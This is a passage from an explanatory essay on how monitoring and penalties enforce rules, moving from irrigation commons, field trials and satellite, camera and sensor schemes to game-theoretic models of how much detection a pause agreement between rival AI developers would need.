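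The measured effect probably understates how much monitoring reduces use where communities carry it out. The researchers compared all the communities chosen for monitoring, including those that never started it, with all the others. This keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the result. If a share u of the chosen communities monitor, and monitoring reduces use by e where it happens, the average reduction is u × e. At 30% uptake, the trial would record 30% of the true effect.

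*Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* follows up the Brazilian trial in the state of Ceará, where few of the 80 communities took up monitoring despite careful preparation. Communities were less likely to monitor if their leaders, or the residents generally, found it hard to coordinate. Groundwater is also difficult to measure, the instruments did not work everywhere, and the organisations running the scheme had a weaker presence on the ground than elsewhere. The communities that most need monitoring because they cooperate poorly may therefore be the least able to organise it.

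The evidence is more discouraging where monitors have no power over the people they monitor. An earlier Ugandan trial, in which Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson encouraged patients to monitor their local clinics, had reported a large fall in child deaths. Other researchers then ran a similar programme across 376 health centres and followed more than 14,000 households. *The Weakness of Bottom Up Accountability* reports that treatment and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but people did not use the clinics more and their health did not improve. It also found no sign that monitoring by citizens had improved the treatment. The patients were monitoring professionals whose jobs they did not control, unlike farmers monitoring neighbours who also monitor them.

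People who monitor the environment for their communities increasingly face harassment, and some have been killed. The monitors Ostrom described in Spain and Japan rarely faced such serious harm, because the offenders were neighbours they expected to go on living alongside.

### Talk, fines and full information in the laboratory

Experiments with students let researchers add or remove a penalty while keeping everything else the same. The drawback is that the participants are mostly strangers playing for small sums over an hour or two.

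Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner ran the best-known series of experiments, described in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared one whose return per token fell as the group put more in. Groups given a generous supply of tokens earned only 21% of the maximum possible gain from the shared investment. They earned 37% when players could pay a fee to fine one another but could not talk. Subtracting the fees and fines left 9%, so they did worse than when they could not fine one another.

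Groups that could talk did much better even without penalties. Groups that met once and chose to set up their own system of fines did best. They earned 93% of the possible gain, and 90% after subtracting fees and fines, because they rarely needed to use the system. But only a few groups did this, and because they chose to, the selection problem applies in the laboratory too. Groups that can agree on a system of fines after one conversation might have done well without it.

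Marco Janssen and colleagues (2010) tested penalties and communication in a more lifelike setting than earlier experiments. Players moved around a screen collecting tokens that grew back over time, so they had to decide when and where to harvest as well as how much. They paid to punish one another, but this did not increase the group's harvest unless they could also talk.

Talk also helps when some users are better placed than others. Herne, Kuyper and Lappalainen (2023), in *The Mode of Communication as a Driver*, put 168 people in groups of three, modelled on farmers along a canal. All three paid towards a shared supply, then drew from it in a fixed order, so the first two could empty it and leave nothing for the third. Groups contributed more when they could chat for a minute in each round. When players also had unenforced instructions to justify their proposals, consider the others' point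 of view and show respect, their place in the order had less effect on how much they contributed.

Players in these games do not always punish the right people. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the same experiment run with 16 groups of participants around the world. Four players each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the four players together received 1.6. After seeing what the others had given, a player could spend tokens to take away three times as many from someone else.

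In some places people punished only those who gave little, but in others they punished generous players just as much. This "antisocial punishment" was sometimes enough to cancel the improvement that punishment otherwise brought. It was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of conduct such as tax evasion. Revenge is a likely motive, since a player who lost tokens for giving little may suspect that the generous players were responsible.

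The games gave every player the same power to punish for any reason, with no one to hear an appeal. Unaccountable punishment can be aimed at people who keep the rules as easily as at those who break them. Valencia's farmers had written rules, officers they elected, and a court. This difference may partly explain why accountable monitors did so well in the review of cases.

Showing everyone what everyone else does can backfire as well. In Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues (2020), *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*, the researchers had 104 students in Montpellier play 20 rounds in groups of four. Each player could take up to 10 tokens from a shared account. A player who took y tokens when the group took Y in total earned

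3y − 0.01875Y².

If all four take 5, each earns 7.5, which is the best they can do together. If three take 5 and the fourth takes 10, the fourth earns about 18.3 and the others about 3.3 each. Each player always earns more by taking 10, but if all four do so, they earn nothing.

All the players learned the group's total after each round. In one version, the computer also showed them each person's choice without naming anyone. In a second, players decided whether to show their own choices. In a third, they could also show a false number. Groups took less when disclosure was voluntary than when it was automatic. The least cooperative players misreported to their advantage, and the researchers thought this might weaken the benefit in the long run.

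The likely reason is that people copy what they see. In an earlier game that Dubois and colleagues described, players who saw everyone's choices and earnings took more than players who saw only the total, because they tended to imitate the highest earners, who were also the least cooperative. Similar information had increased contributions in a different game, in which players paid into a common pot, so the effect depends on the setting. Better monitoring therefore may not improve behaviour. If a system reports every breach but no one responds, people may mainly learn how much others can break the rules without penalty.

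### Penalties that start small

The randomised field trials tested monitoring, and the laboratory games tested penalties that players could impose on each other. Neither compared graduated penalties with flat ones, so the evidence for starting with small penalties comes almost entirely from the case studies.

Of the commons with graduated sanctions, 13 of 20 succeeded, compared with 4 of 16 without them, but those without might have had heavy fines for every offence or no fines at all. If most of the failures had no working penalties, the comparison shows that penalties help but not whether they should be graduated. Ghate and Nagendra compared three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated penalties in their rules. Only the successful community applied them strictly, so the difference between success and failure lay in enforcement.

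The evidence for graduated sanctions also depends on which cases researchers include. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas (2009) drew on 112 studies for *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*, the first version of their review, and counted 40 cases that supported graduated sanctions and 8 that did not. The published version, which included only cases from detailed studies, had 25 in support and 11 against. Support for accountable monitors was similarly strong in both versions, at 49 cases to 5 and then 35 to 3.

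The causation may also run the other way, with small fines common in successful commons because few people there were breaking the rules to begin with. Villagers can fine water thieves lightly when theft is rare, but may feel they have to be harsh when it is widespread. Castellón's low fines could have come about this way.

A fair test of graduated sanctions would have to keep the total penalty the same. One set of villages could fine every theft 6, while another fined the first theft 2, the second 4 and the third 12. Anyone caught three times would pay 18 under either scale, but a first offender, or someone wrongly accused for the first time, would pay three times as much under the flat scale. If Ostrom is right, these people should be more willing to keep following the rules in the villages with the rising scale. If a small fine is only a price, as in Glick's reading of Castellón, those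 villages should see more first thefts, and researchers could check whether the heavier third fine makes up for them.

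## What automated monitoring has changed in forests, factories and clinics

The trials in Liberia, Uganda and elsewhere relied on people who visited a forest or a well and reported what they saw. Since the early 2000s, governments and charities have given much of this work to satellites, cameras and sensors, which can observe every day for little more than the price of the equipment. Cheap observation alone has not reliably made people keep rules. Some schemes cut deforestation or absenteeism sharply, others changed nothing, and one lost its whole effect within months although the monitoring continued.

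### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

Brazil launched DETER, a satellite alert system for the Amazon, in 2004. It detects new clearings in close to real time and sends daily alerts to IBAMA, the federal environmental enforcement agency, and to state agencies, which use them to plan inspections. Inspectors check that landowners are obeying the Forest Code, which limits clearing on private land, and that nobody is encroaching on public land.

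Inspectors go where clearing is worst, so a simple comparison could hide their effect, as it may have done with the guarded forests in India. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) avoids this problem by using cloud cover. Clouds block the satellites' view, so cloudy areas get fewer DETER alerts and less presence from the authorities, for reasons unrelated to how much landowners there want to clear.

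In an invented example, inspectors make four fewer visits a year to cloudy districts than to otherwise similar clear ones, and the cloudy districts lose 20 more hectares of forest. If clouds affect clearing only by keeping inspectors away, each missed visit accounts for five hectares. The study used the same reasoning and concluded that monitoring and enforcement curbed deforestation. The assumption about clouds is its weak point. Cloudy places also tend to be wet, and wet forest is harder to burn, which would probably make the inspectors' effect look smaller than it is.

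This is evidence for the combined effect of alerts and inspectors. In 2019, when the federal government was planning to cut funding for both, Climate Policy Initiative's *O Brasil sabe como deter o desmatamento na Amazônia* projected that halving the monitoring and enforcement budget could raise deforestation in the Amazon by 45%. Two of the three economists worked at Climate Policy Initiative.

Satellite alerts also covered the Peruvian Amazon, but they rarely reached the people living there in time to be useful. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) evaluated a programme that passed alerts from Global Forest Watch, an online forest-monitoring service, to indigenous communities, trained some of their members to use the alerts and paid them to patrol. The researchers randomly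 assigned the programme to 39 of the 76 communities in the Peruvian part of the six-country trials.

Forest loss was 52% lower than in the comparison communities in the first year and 21% lower in the second, according to Rainforest Foundation US, a charity that helped run the programme. The reductions were largest in the communities facing the most immediate threats from illegal gold mining, logging and coca growing. The estimated effect may have shrunk in the second year because the patrols slackened, because the people clearing the forest adapted, or only because 76 communities are too few for a stable estimate.

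Because the chosen communities received alerts, training and pay together, the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. The alerts alone had previously done little because hardly anyone who could act on them had seen them.

Patrols could not always deal with what they found. Scientific American reported that the people clearing the forest were often outsiders, so village rules had little effect on them. *Smartphones and Satellite Imagery* (Bewick and Ruiz, 2019) described how monitors in one remote community, Buen Jardín de Callarú, spent weeks planning a raid with the Peruvian authorities. The police had to catch the culprits in the act, so a satellite picture of a cleared field was not enough for an arrest.

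### Cameras for teachers and time stamps for nurses

Two experiments in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan come unusually close to a controlled comparison. The charity Seva Mandir ran the monitoring in both, a few years apart and with similar equipment, but one scheme worked and the other collapsed.

Seva Mandir ran small village schools, each with one teacher and about 20 pupils, and many of the teachers were often absent. In 57 schools it gave the teacher a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. The teacher had to take a photograph with the pupils at the beginning and end of each school day, and Seva Mandir based the teacher's pay on the days the photographs recorded. The evaluation relied on unannounced visits as well as the cameras.

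*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) found that teacher absence fell by 21 percentage points relative to schools without cameras. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil to about the 57th percentile. The paper also modelled how teachers chose between working and staying away, and concluded that they responded strongly to the money. The organisation that wanted the teachers to attend also paid them, so it could easily apply the rule. *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India*, by J-PAL, the research network behind both experiments, noted that government schools did not have this freedom.

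The nurses were government employees at small rural health centres, which a survey in 2002 and 2003 had found closed 56% of the time. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) describe in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* how Seva Mandir fixed a register to the wall of each monitored centre and supplied a locked, password-protected machine that printed the date and time. The nurse had to sign and stamp the register three times a day. Seva Mandir monitored the nurse every Monday in 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres and used another 39 for comparison.

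The district's chief medical officer announced the penalties. A nurse absent on more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each recorded absence, and she would be suspended if this happened in a second month. Seva Mandir collected the registers, worked out the absences and passed the results to the local health centre that supervised each nurse. The centre paid her wages and was supposed to make the deductions.

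In the first six months of the scheme, researchers who visited unannounced on monitored days found the nurse present 59% of the time, against 30% in the comparison centres. From November 2006 to June 2007 the figure was 43% in both groups, and by July 2007 the monitored nurses were less likely to be present on Mondays than nurses in the comparison centres.

The machines kept working, but nurses could write in the register that they had been at a meeting or doing a survey, and if the supervising centre accepted this, they were counted as present that day. Only the supervisors knew whether the excuse was true. Nurses claimed more and more of these exempt days, and the local administration let them.

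One excused absence was often enough to spare a nurse the fine, which applied only if she was absent on more than half of the monitored days. A nurse who missed three of four monitored Mondays stood to lose three days' pay. If she got one of those absences excused, her recorded absences fell to two days in four, and she lost nothing.

The researchers concluded that the local health administration gave nurses' attendance little priority and had undermined the scheme from inside. The steep penalties may also have contributed, since supervisors who had to suspend a colleague for a second bad month had a reason to accept her excuses. Castellón's guards also had to get along with the people they fined, but the fines were only a few pennies.

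Better nurse attendance did not bring in more patients even while the scheme was working, according to J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*. Most villagers had already turned to private practitioners and healers. Attendance was only a means to better health care. Cameras in the schools did improve learning, so what Seva Mandir measured there was closer to its goal.

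### Pollution monitors that people could not edit

China's central government relied on local officials for air pollution data while holding them responsible for the pollution, which gave them reason to make the air look cleaner than it was. The government then automated the monitoring stations, and cities switched over on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the readings just before and just after each switch. Changing the equipment would not make the air itself suddenly dirtier, so a sudden rise in recorded pollution must come from the reporting.

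Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. A chart published by the American Economic Association shows an increase in more than 70% of the cities, which suggests that manipulation was widespread. In an earlier version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in cities with lower incomes and dirtier air.

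Online searches for face masks and air filters, which are good predictors of purchases, rose after the switch. People had been buying too little protection because the old figures misled them. The findings concern reporting and do not show that factories went on to emit less. They also make any new monitoring system harder to interpret, since the first sign that it works may be a sudden rise in recorded breaches.

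Accurate instruments can still miss pollution if they don't run every day. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations take a reading only once every six days, on a fixed schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure the air around them every day and found it significantly worse when the stations were not recording. The air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days, according to an *Economist* article reproduced in Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon*. Where the authorities closed a station, pollution on the old monitoring days soon rose to match the other days.

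The average difference of 1.6% is small, but it was larger when a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the cleaner air. Under this schedule, a polluter can look compliant by limiting emissions on about 61 days a year. If officials picked 61 days at random without announcing them in advance, the polluter would have to limit emissions every day to be safe, at no extra cost to the officials.

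States could also avoid taking readings on polluted days. A monitor could usually miss up to 25% of its required readings in a quarter, and in many states the agency that ran the monitors also forecast the air quality. Mu, Rubin and Zou devised a test for this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. If an agency switches monitors off on purpose, the gaps in its data should fall on the days when its own forecasts led it to issue a pollution alert.

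Relying on data from past inspections can leave a gap in monitoring, because an inspector who always searches where past offences occurred becomes predictable. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models inspectors who use past data to decide where to search. In the model, the data lose their value if inspectors care only about catching offences today. Inspectors who also want to learn something for later keep watching, and offences fall.

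### Sensors and fines in Gujarat

The clearest test of whether sensors alone change behaviour comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Coal-burning plants there must install pollution controls and keep the concentration of particles in their chimney gas below a limit. Inspectors visited occasionally, and about a third of the plants in the study exceeded the limit. Penalties could be severe, but the regulator usually reserved them for the worst offences, so plants with routine violations had little reason to change.

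Gujarat was the first of three interested states to require continuous emissions monitors, which sit in the chimney and transmit readings all day. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) report that the monitors had no effect on emissions in a randomised trial run before the state did anything else with the data. Under the existing rules, the regulator could use the readings to decide where to send inspectors, but only a sample that an inspector took in person could justify a penalty.

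The same researchers then helped the regulator set up a permit market around the city of Surat. All 318 plants in the experiment had to install monitors. The researchers randomly assigned 162 of them to the market and left the other 156 under the old rules. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram of particles during a period of four to six weeks. The regulator gave out 80% of the permits free and auctioned the rest, and plants could then trade their permits.

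At the end of a period, a plant with too few permits had a week to buy more. After that, it was fined 200 rupees for each kilogram it was short, twice the market's price ceiling. The regulator took the fine from a deposit the plant had paid in advance, which the plant then had to top up. A plant 100 kilograms short therefore paid 20,000 rupees, while the missing permits would have cost about 1,270 rupees at the first period's average bid.

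The regulator fined a couple of plants in that first period, which showed that it meant to enforce the rules. Over the ten periods, plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. They emitted 20% to 30% less than the plants under the old rules. The market also cut the running cost of pollution control by about 11% for a given level of emissions.

The market rules also required the regulator to fill gaps in a monitor's data with emissions estimates that rose as more data went missing. Switching off a monitor therefore raised a plant's bill, and plants in the market reported more regularly than plants outside it. The American rules, by contrast, ignored days with missing data. Gujarat's rule was somewhat unfair, since a plant that lost its internet connection paid the same as one that switched off its monitor on purpose.

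Some of the fall in emissions came from tighter limits rather than better compliance. The permits turned out to allow less total pollution than the old limits had, and the regulator then lowered the total from 280 to 170 tons a month when it saw how cheaply plants were coping. The experiment also had no group that faced automatic fines without trading, so we can't tell how much the fines achieved alone. Together with the earlier trial, though, it shows that the same sensors had no effect until their readings carried legal and financial consequences.

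The researchers proposed the idea to Indian regulators in 2010, a government panel drew up technical standards for the monitors in 2013, and trading began in 2019. Mongabay India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) quoted a critic who thought it too early to burden regulators with running markets and levying penalties, and who said the markets depend entirely on monitors with transparent, working data. Gujarat has nevertheless started on a second market, in Ahmedabad, and Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

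### When the offender changes the offence

A working dust sensor on a chimney stays useful because the chimney emits the same sort of dust every year, but a fraudster can write different emails once a filter has learned to catch the old ones. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies what AI detection can do against opponents who adapt in this way.

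In their model a regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm then decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and penalises the conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the conduct so that the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch. Penalties have an upper limit. The model has three equilibria, in each of which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

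- **Full compliance:** the firm never starts.
- **Harm until recognition:** the firm offends until the regulator catches it once, and then stops.
- **Persistent redesign:** the firm changes the offence each time it is caught and carries on.

A simplified version shows where the boundaries come from. Let the firm gain g a month from the offence, and let q be the chance each month that the regulator recognises it. The penalty is S and a redesign costs R. One version of the offence lasts 1/q months on average, so it earns g/q before the penalty arrives. Ignoring the difference between money now and money later, the firm starts if g/q is more than S, and redesigns if g/q is more than S + R. It therefore goes on redesigning as long as

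q < g/(S + R),

and it complies from the start only if q is above g/S. With a gain of 10 a month, a penalty of 20 and a redesign cost of 20, the boundaries are 0.25 and 0.5. If AI brings the cost of a redesign down to 5, the lower boundary rises to 0.4. The table gives the average results over 100 months.

| Chance of recognition each month | Months of harm (redesign costs 20) | Cases for the regulator (redesign costs 20) | Months of harm (redesign costs 5) | Cases for the regulator (redesign costs 5) |
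|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.3 | about 3 | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.45 | about 2 | 1 | about 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the regulator's work and prevents no harm, because the firm replaces every version that the regulator shuts down. Once recognition is quick enough to make a redesign unprofitable, both the harm and the regulator's work nearly disappear. In the model of Jin and colleagues, AI detection can move the firm from persistent redesign to harm until recognition, but only if the regulator invests enough to cross this threshold. A regulator that invests too little may see no reduction in harm and conclude that AI detection does not work.

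The threshold rises when the firm has AI too, because AI makes redesign cheaper. In the table, a regulator with a 0.3 chance of recognising the offence each month beats a firm without AI but loses to a firm with it. Larger penalties would lower the threshold, so the assumption that penalties have a limit matters a lot.

When people must check every violation that an AI flags and there are too few reviewers, the detector's rate of false positives matters as much as the share of real violations it catches. Suppose reviewers can check 100 flags a week. A cautious detector flags 60 real violations and raises 40 false alarms, and the reviewers confirm all 60. A more sensitive detector flags 80 real violations but raises 320 false alarms. Reviewers who check these flags in random order get through a quarter of them and confirm only about 20 violations, so enforcement falls by two-thirds even though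 the detector catches more.

The model does not estimate where the threshold lies in any real market, and nobody has yet tested it in the field. The model is most plausible where variants are cheap to make. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article with the same threshold, gives phishing, robocalls and investment scams as examples. It also distinguishes detection from recognition and argues that the important factor is how quickly an agency learns new patterns of conduct.

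### From signal to response

The farmer on a Spanish canal who was tempted to steal water faced an expected penalty of pS, the chance of being caught times the fine. The automated schemes show that this leaves something out. A breach that a machine records still has to lead somebody to act. If r is the chance that they do, the expected penalty is

p × r × S.

Automation raises p, the probability that a breach is detected. The stamped registers in Rajasthan brought p close to 1 on monitored days, but supervisors then drove r, the probability that a detected breach is punished, towards zero. If the punishment is S, a scheme that catches one breach in five and punishes half of those has an expected penalty of 0.1S per breach, twice that of a scheme that catches every breach and punishes one in twenty.

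Monitoring was likely to bring a response for the teachers and the Gujarat plants because a fixed rule tied money to the record and the people applying the rule wanted the scheme to succeed. That support seems to matter more than the rule. Brazil's inspectors chose which alerts to follow up and still reduced deforestation, whereas the nurses' supervisors had a written schedule of fines and avoided applying it. Because the supervisors could accept excuses, evasion also took the nurses almost no effort. In the redesign model, almost no amount of monitoring could have deterred it, since a nurse needed only one line in a register to turn an absence into a meeting. A forest clearing is much harder to relabel because the bare ground is still there when the clouds lift.

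Monitoring sometimes changed behavior without any penalty. Once Chinese city dwellers knew how bad the air was, they looked for masks and filters to protect themselves.

Wherever the people or firms being monitored changed their behavior, someone with authority over them could act on the signal, whether a state agency, an employer or a regulator holding a deposit. The Peruvian communities came closest to policing a resource themselves, but many of the people they monitored were outsiders, and only the state could make arrests. None of these studies tested automated signals among equals with no authority over one another, which is the position rival AI developers would be in.

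## When an agreement enforces itself

Rival AI developers have no authority over one another, but each can punish a violation without anyone's permission by ending its own restraint. The agreement enforces itself if the prospect of that response makes secretly pushing ahead a worse choice than complying.

Whether an agreement enforces itself depends on four payoffs. T is what a developer gets from a breakout that its rival fails to answer, C is what each gets when both hold back, R is what each gets when both race, and S is what a developer gets by waiting while its rival advances. T replaces x in the payoff table for two developers, and S no longer stands for a fine. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) sets T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1 and S = 0.6 for a pause between two rival countries. Because T > C > R > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both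 sides race.

### How many breaches the monitors have to catch

Suppose the two developers face the same choice every period, without end. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next period compared with this one. This weight is low for a developer that is impatient or doubts that the contest will go on. Both developers hold back until the monitors report a breach, then race permanently. The monitors detect a breach in the period it happens with probability q, and they never report a breach that didn't happen.

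A developer that cheats once gains T − C straight away. If the monitors catch it, it loses C − R in every later period, and those losses add up to δ(C − R)/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if the gain is no bigger than q times the loss, which means

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C) / (δ(C − R)).

With Gan's payoffs, a developer gains 0.7 from one breach and loses 1.5 in each later period of racing. At δ = 0.9, all the later periods together count nine times as much as the present one, so the total loss is 13.5. Restraint therefore holds if the monitors catch at least about 5% of breaches. The threshold is the same for a developer that plans to cheat every period until somebody notices.

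Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves this condition and has checked the proof by computer. He also shows that no other response to public alarms can sustain permanent restraint at a lower detection rate, provided a developer can always secure at least R by racing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) applies the same calculation to a cartel of two sellers who keep prices high and permanently abandon the arrangement once one detects an undercut.

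Now suppose that one breakout settles the contest. If the monitors find it in time, the rival restarts and both end up racing, with a payoff of R. If they don't, the cheat gets T and there is no later period in which to make it pay. Cheating is worth qR + (1 − q)T on average, and this is no better than C if

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With the same payoffs, that is 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32%, so the monitors have to be six times as good.

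The 5% figure also depends heavily on δ:

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Breaches the monitors must catch in the repeated game |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.3 | no detection rate is high enough |

Repetition helps mainly by making the gain from a breach temporary, so it does not help when the gain is permanent. Suppose the game continues forever, but a developer that escapes detection in the first period keeps its lead and earns T in every later period. The threshold is then (T − C)/(δ(T − R)), or about 35% at δ = 0.9, which is slightly higher than in the single contest.

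In a commons such as a shared irrigation canal, a stolen turn of water is worth one watering. Two weeks later the thief has no more power over his neighbours than he had before, and they can still decide what to do about him. Guards who catch one theft in twenty may be good enough for a canal, but monitoring that weak would do almost nothing against a breakout that decides who leads in AI. Villages have lived with patchy monitoring for centuries, but for this reason that is weak evidence that developers could. Graduated sanctions are also hard to carry over to AI, because a small first penalty makes sense only if a later offence can be punished more heavily.

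Some rules for developers are closer to the irrigation case than others. A company that skips an agreed safety test before a release gains a few weeks of sales, and its rivals can respond at the next release. A company that secretly hands its research over to AI during a pause might gain a permanent lead. The 5% threshold is therefore the better guide for the testing rule, and the 32% threshold is the better guide for the pause.

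### Treaties that nobody can enforce

The low threshold depends on a threat that people would find hard to carry out. After a single breach, both developers race forever, each earning 1 per period when it could earn 2.5. Both would gain from forgiving the breach and starting again, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. If the monitors raised a false alarm in one period out of a hundred, the agreement would last about a hundred periods on average, even if neither developer broke it.

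Countries have no higher authority to enforce their treaties, so the treaties have to be self-enforcing. The economist Scott Barrett used two models of such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), one of them a repeated game in which the parties can renegotiate. In both, a treaty improves little on having none when many countries share the resource. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), he identifies the lack of an enforcer as the real difference between international commons and local ones. Even Castellón's farmers could turn to the king's court to deal with the worst offenders.

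A well-known result in game theory holds that patient players who expect to meet again can sustain any feasible outcome of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Barrett objected that the result assumes players cannot renegotiate, when in practice they often do. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, renegotiated it several times in about ten years. If players can renegotiate, three or more of them may be unable to sustain full cooperation.

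Two players can avoid the problem if the cheater makes amends by holding back for one period while the injured party races. With Gan's payoffs, the injured party earns 3.2 in that period instead of 2.5, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The cheater does better by accepting one period at 0.6 than by refusing and prolonging the dispute. But this penalty is much lighter than endless racing. It lowers the cheater's payoff by 1.9, and at δ = 0.9 the monitors must now catch about 41% of breaches. A longer penalty would reduce that share, but it would also require a developer to hold back while its rival pulled ahead, which it would be unlikely to accept if the lead might be permanent.

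Punishing a treaty partner usually hurts the punisher too, and Barrett argued that larger breaches require harsher punishments, which are less believable. Trade disputes are easier because the penalty can be aimed at one country. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002 against World Trade Organization rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. A developer that responds to a breach by racing can't aim its response in this way. If racing is dangerous, the developer endangers itself as well as the cheat.

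A treaty also has to get countries to join, comply, and make a real change in their behaviour. Barrett thought the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases failed on all three counts. The United States stayed out, and in 2005 Canada's emissions were 30% above its target. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but its limit for that period needed its own consent, so it could ask for a generous one. The Montreal Protocol instead banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Its members never had to use the ban. The threat was believable because carrying it out would have benefited them by keeping production from moving to non-members.

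In a deal between two parties, joining is the easy part, because if either refuses, there is no deal to exploit. With five or six frontier developers, one could stay out and benefit from the others' caution while catching up.

### The response window

Gan's model concerns two parties, a leading country and a follower, and it makes both of them pay for the monitoring. He has in mind proposals such as Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The game runs as follows:

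1. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, m. It is the number of findings per month that the monitors would make, on average, if there were a secret programme to find.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays ηm in advance, where η is the cost of one unit of monitoring.
3. Each country pauses or secretly advances, without knowing what the other has chosen.
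4. If only one advances and the monitors find out within the response window, w months, the other can restart, and both end up racing. If they find out too late or not at all, the breakout succeeds.

The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the technology is worth 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and breaking out is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that does it.

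This is a single contest with a final outcome, so the monitors must have at least a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. With m findings a month and a window of w months, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting it equal to (T − C)/(T − R) and solving for m gives

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

Here ξ is about 0.383. It measures how tempting a breakout is compared with restraint. A country will agree to pay for monitoring only while restraint, less the cost, is still worth at least as much as racing. This sets an upper limit:

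m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27 and starts with a window of 12 months. Deterrence then requires 0.0319 findings a month, and each country would pay for up to 0.0556, so an agreement is possible. The two rates are equal when the window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth to the parties.

At 0.0319 findings a month, these monitors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and a breakout would have a 68% chance of succeeding. A country is deterred only because the 32% chance of ending up in a race cancels the extra gain. If a government wanted to stop breakouts, rather than make them unprofitable on average, holding the chance of success down to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Even with the most monitoring they would pay for, a breakout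 at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

The idea of measuring safety in time comes from nuclear arms control. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as defining conversion time as the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Detection time is one of the factors the agency uses to set its inspection goals. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. A forum post, *AI breakout time* (2026), proposes the same kind of rule for an AI pause. It would cap AI at a level that still leaves a cheater two to three years from dangerous capabilities. Its author thinks institutions need one year, but allows more because estimates of AI progress could be badly wrong.

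The post measures the time until a system can cause mass casualties or improve itself without help, while Gan measures the time until the follower overtakes a leader that has stopped. A pause might leave plenty of time by one measure and very little by the other.

### Why the window shrinks

During a pause the models stay the same, but in Gan's baseline the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts a secret programme in the second year has the same gap to close as at the start, but much more compute to close it with. An outsider would not see this change by comparing the two countries' best models.

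The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, which is knowledge that spreads from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and must rely on its own slower research for the last stretch. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. Over two years of pausing, chip growth cuts this catch-up time to less than half.

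| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

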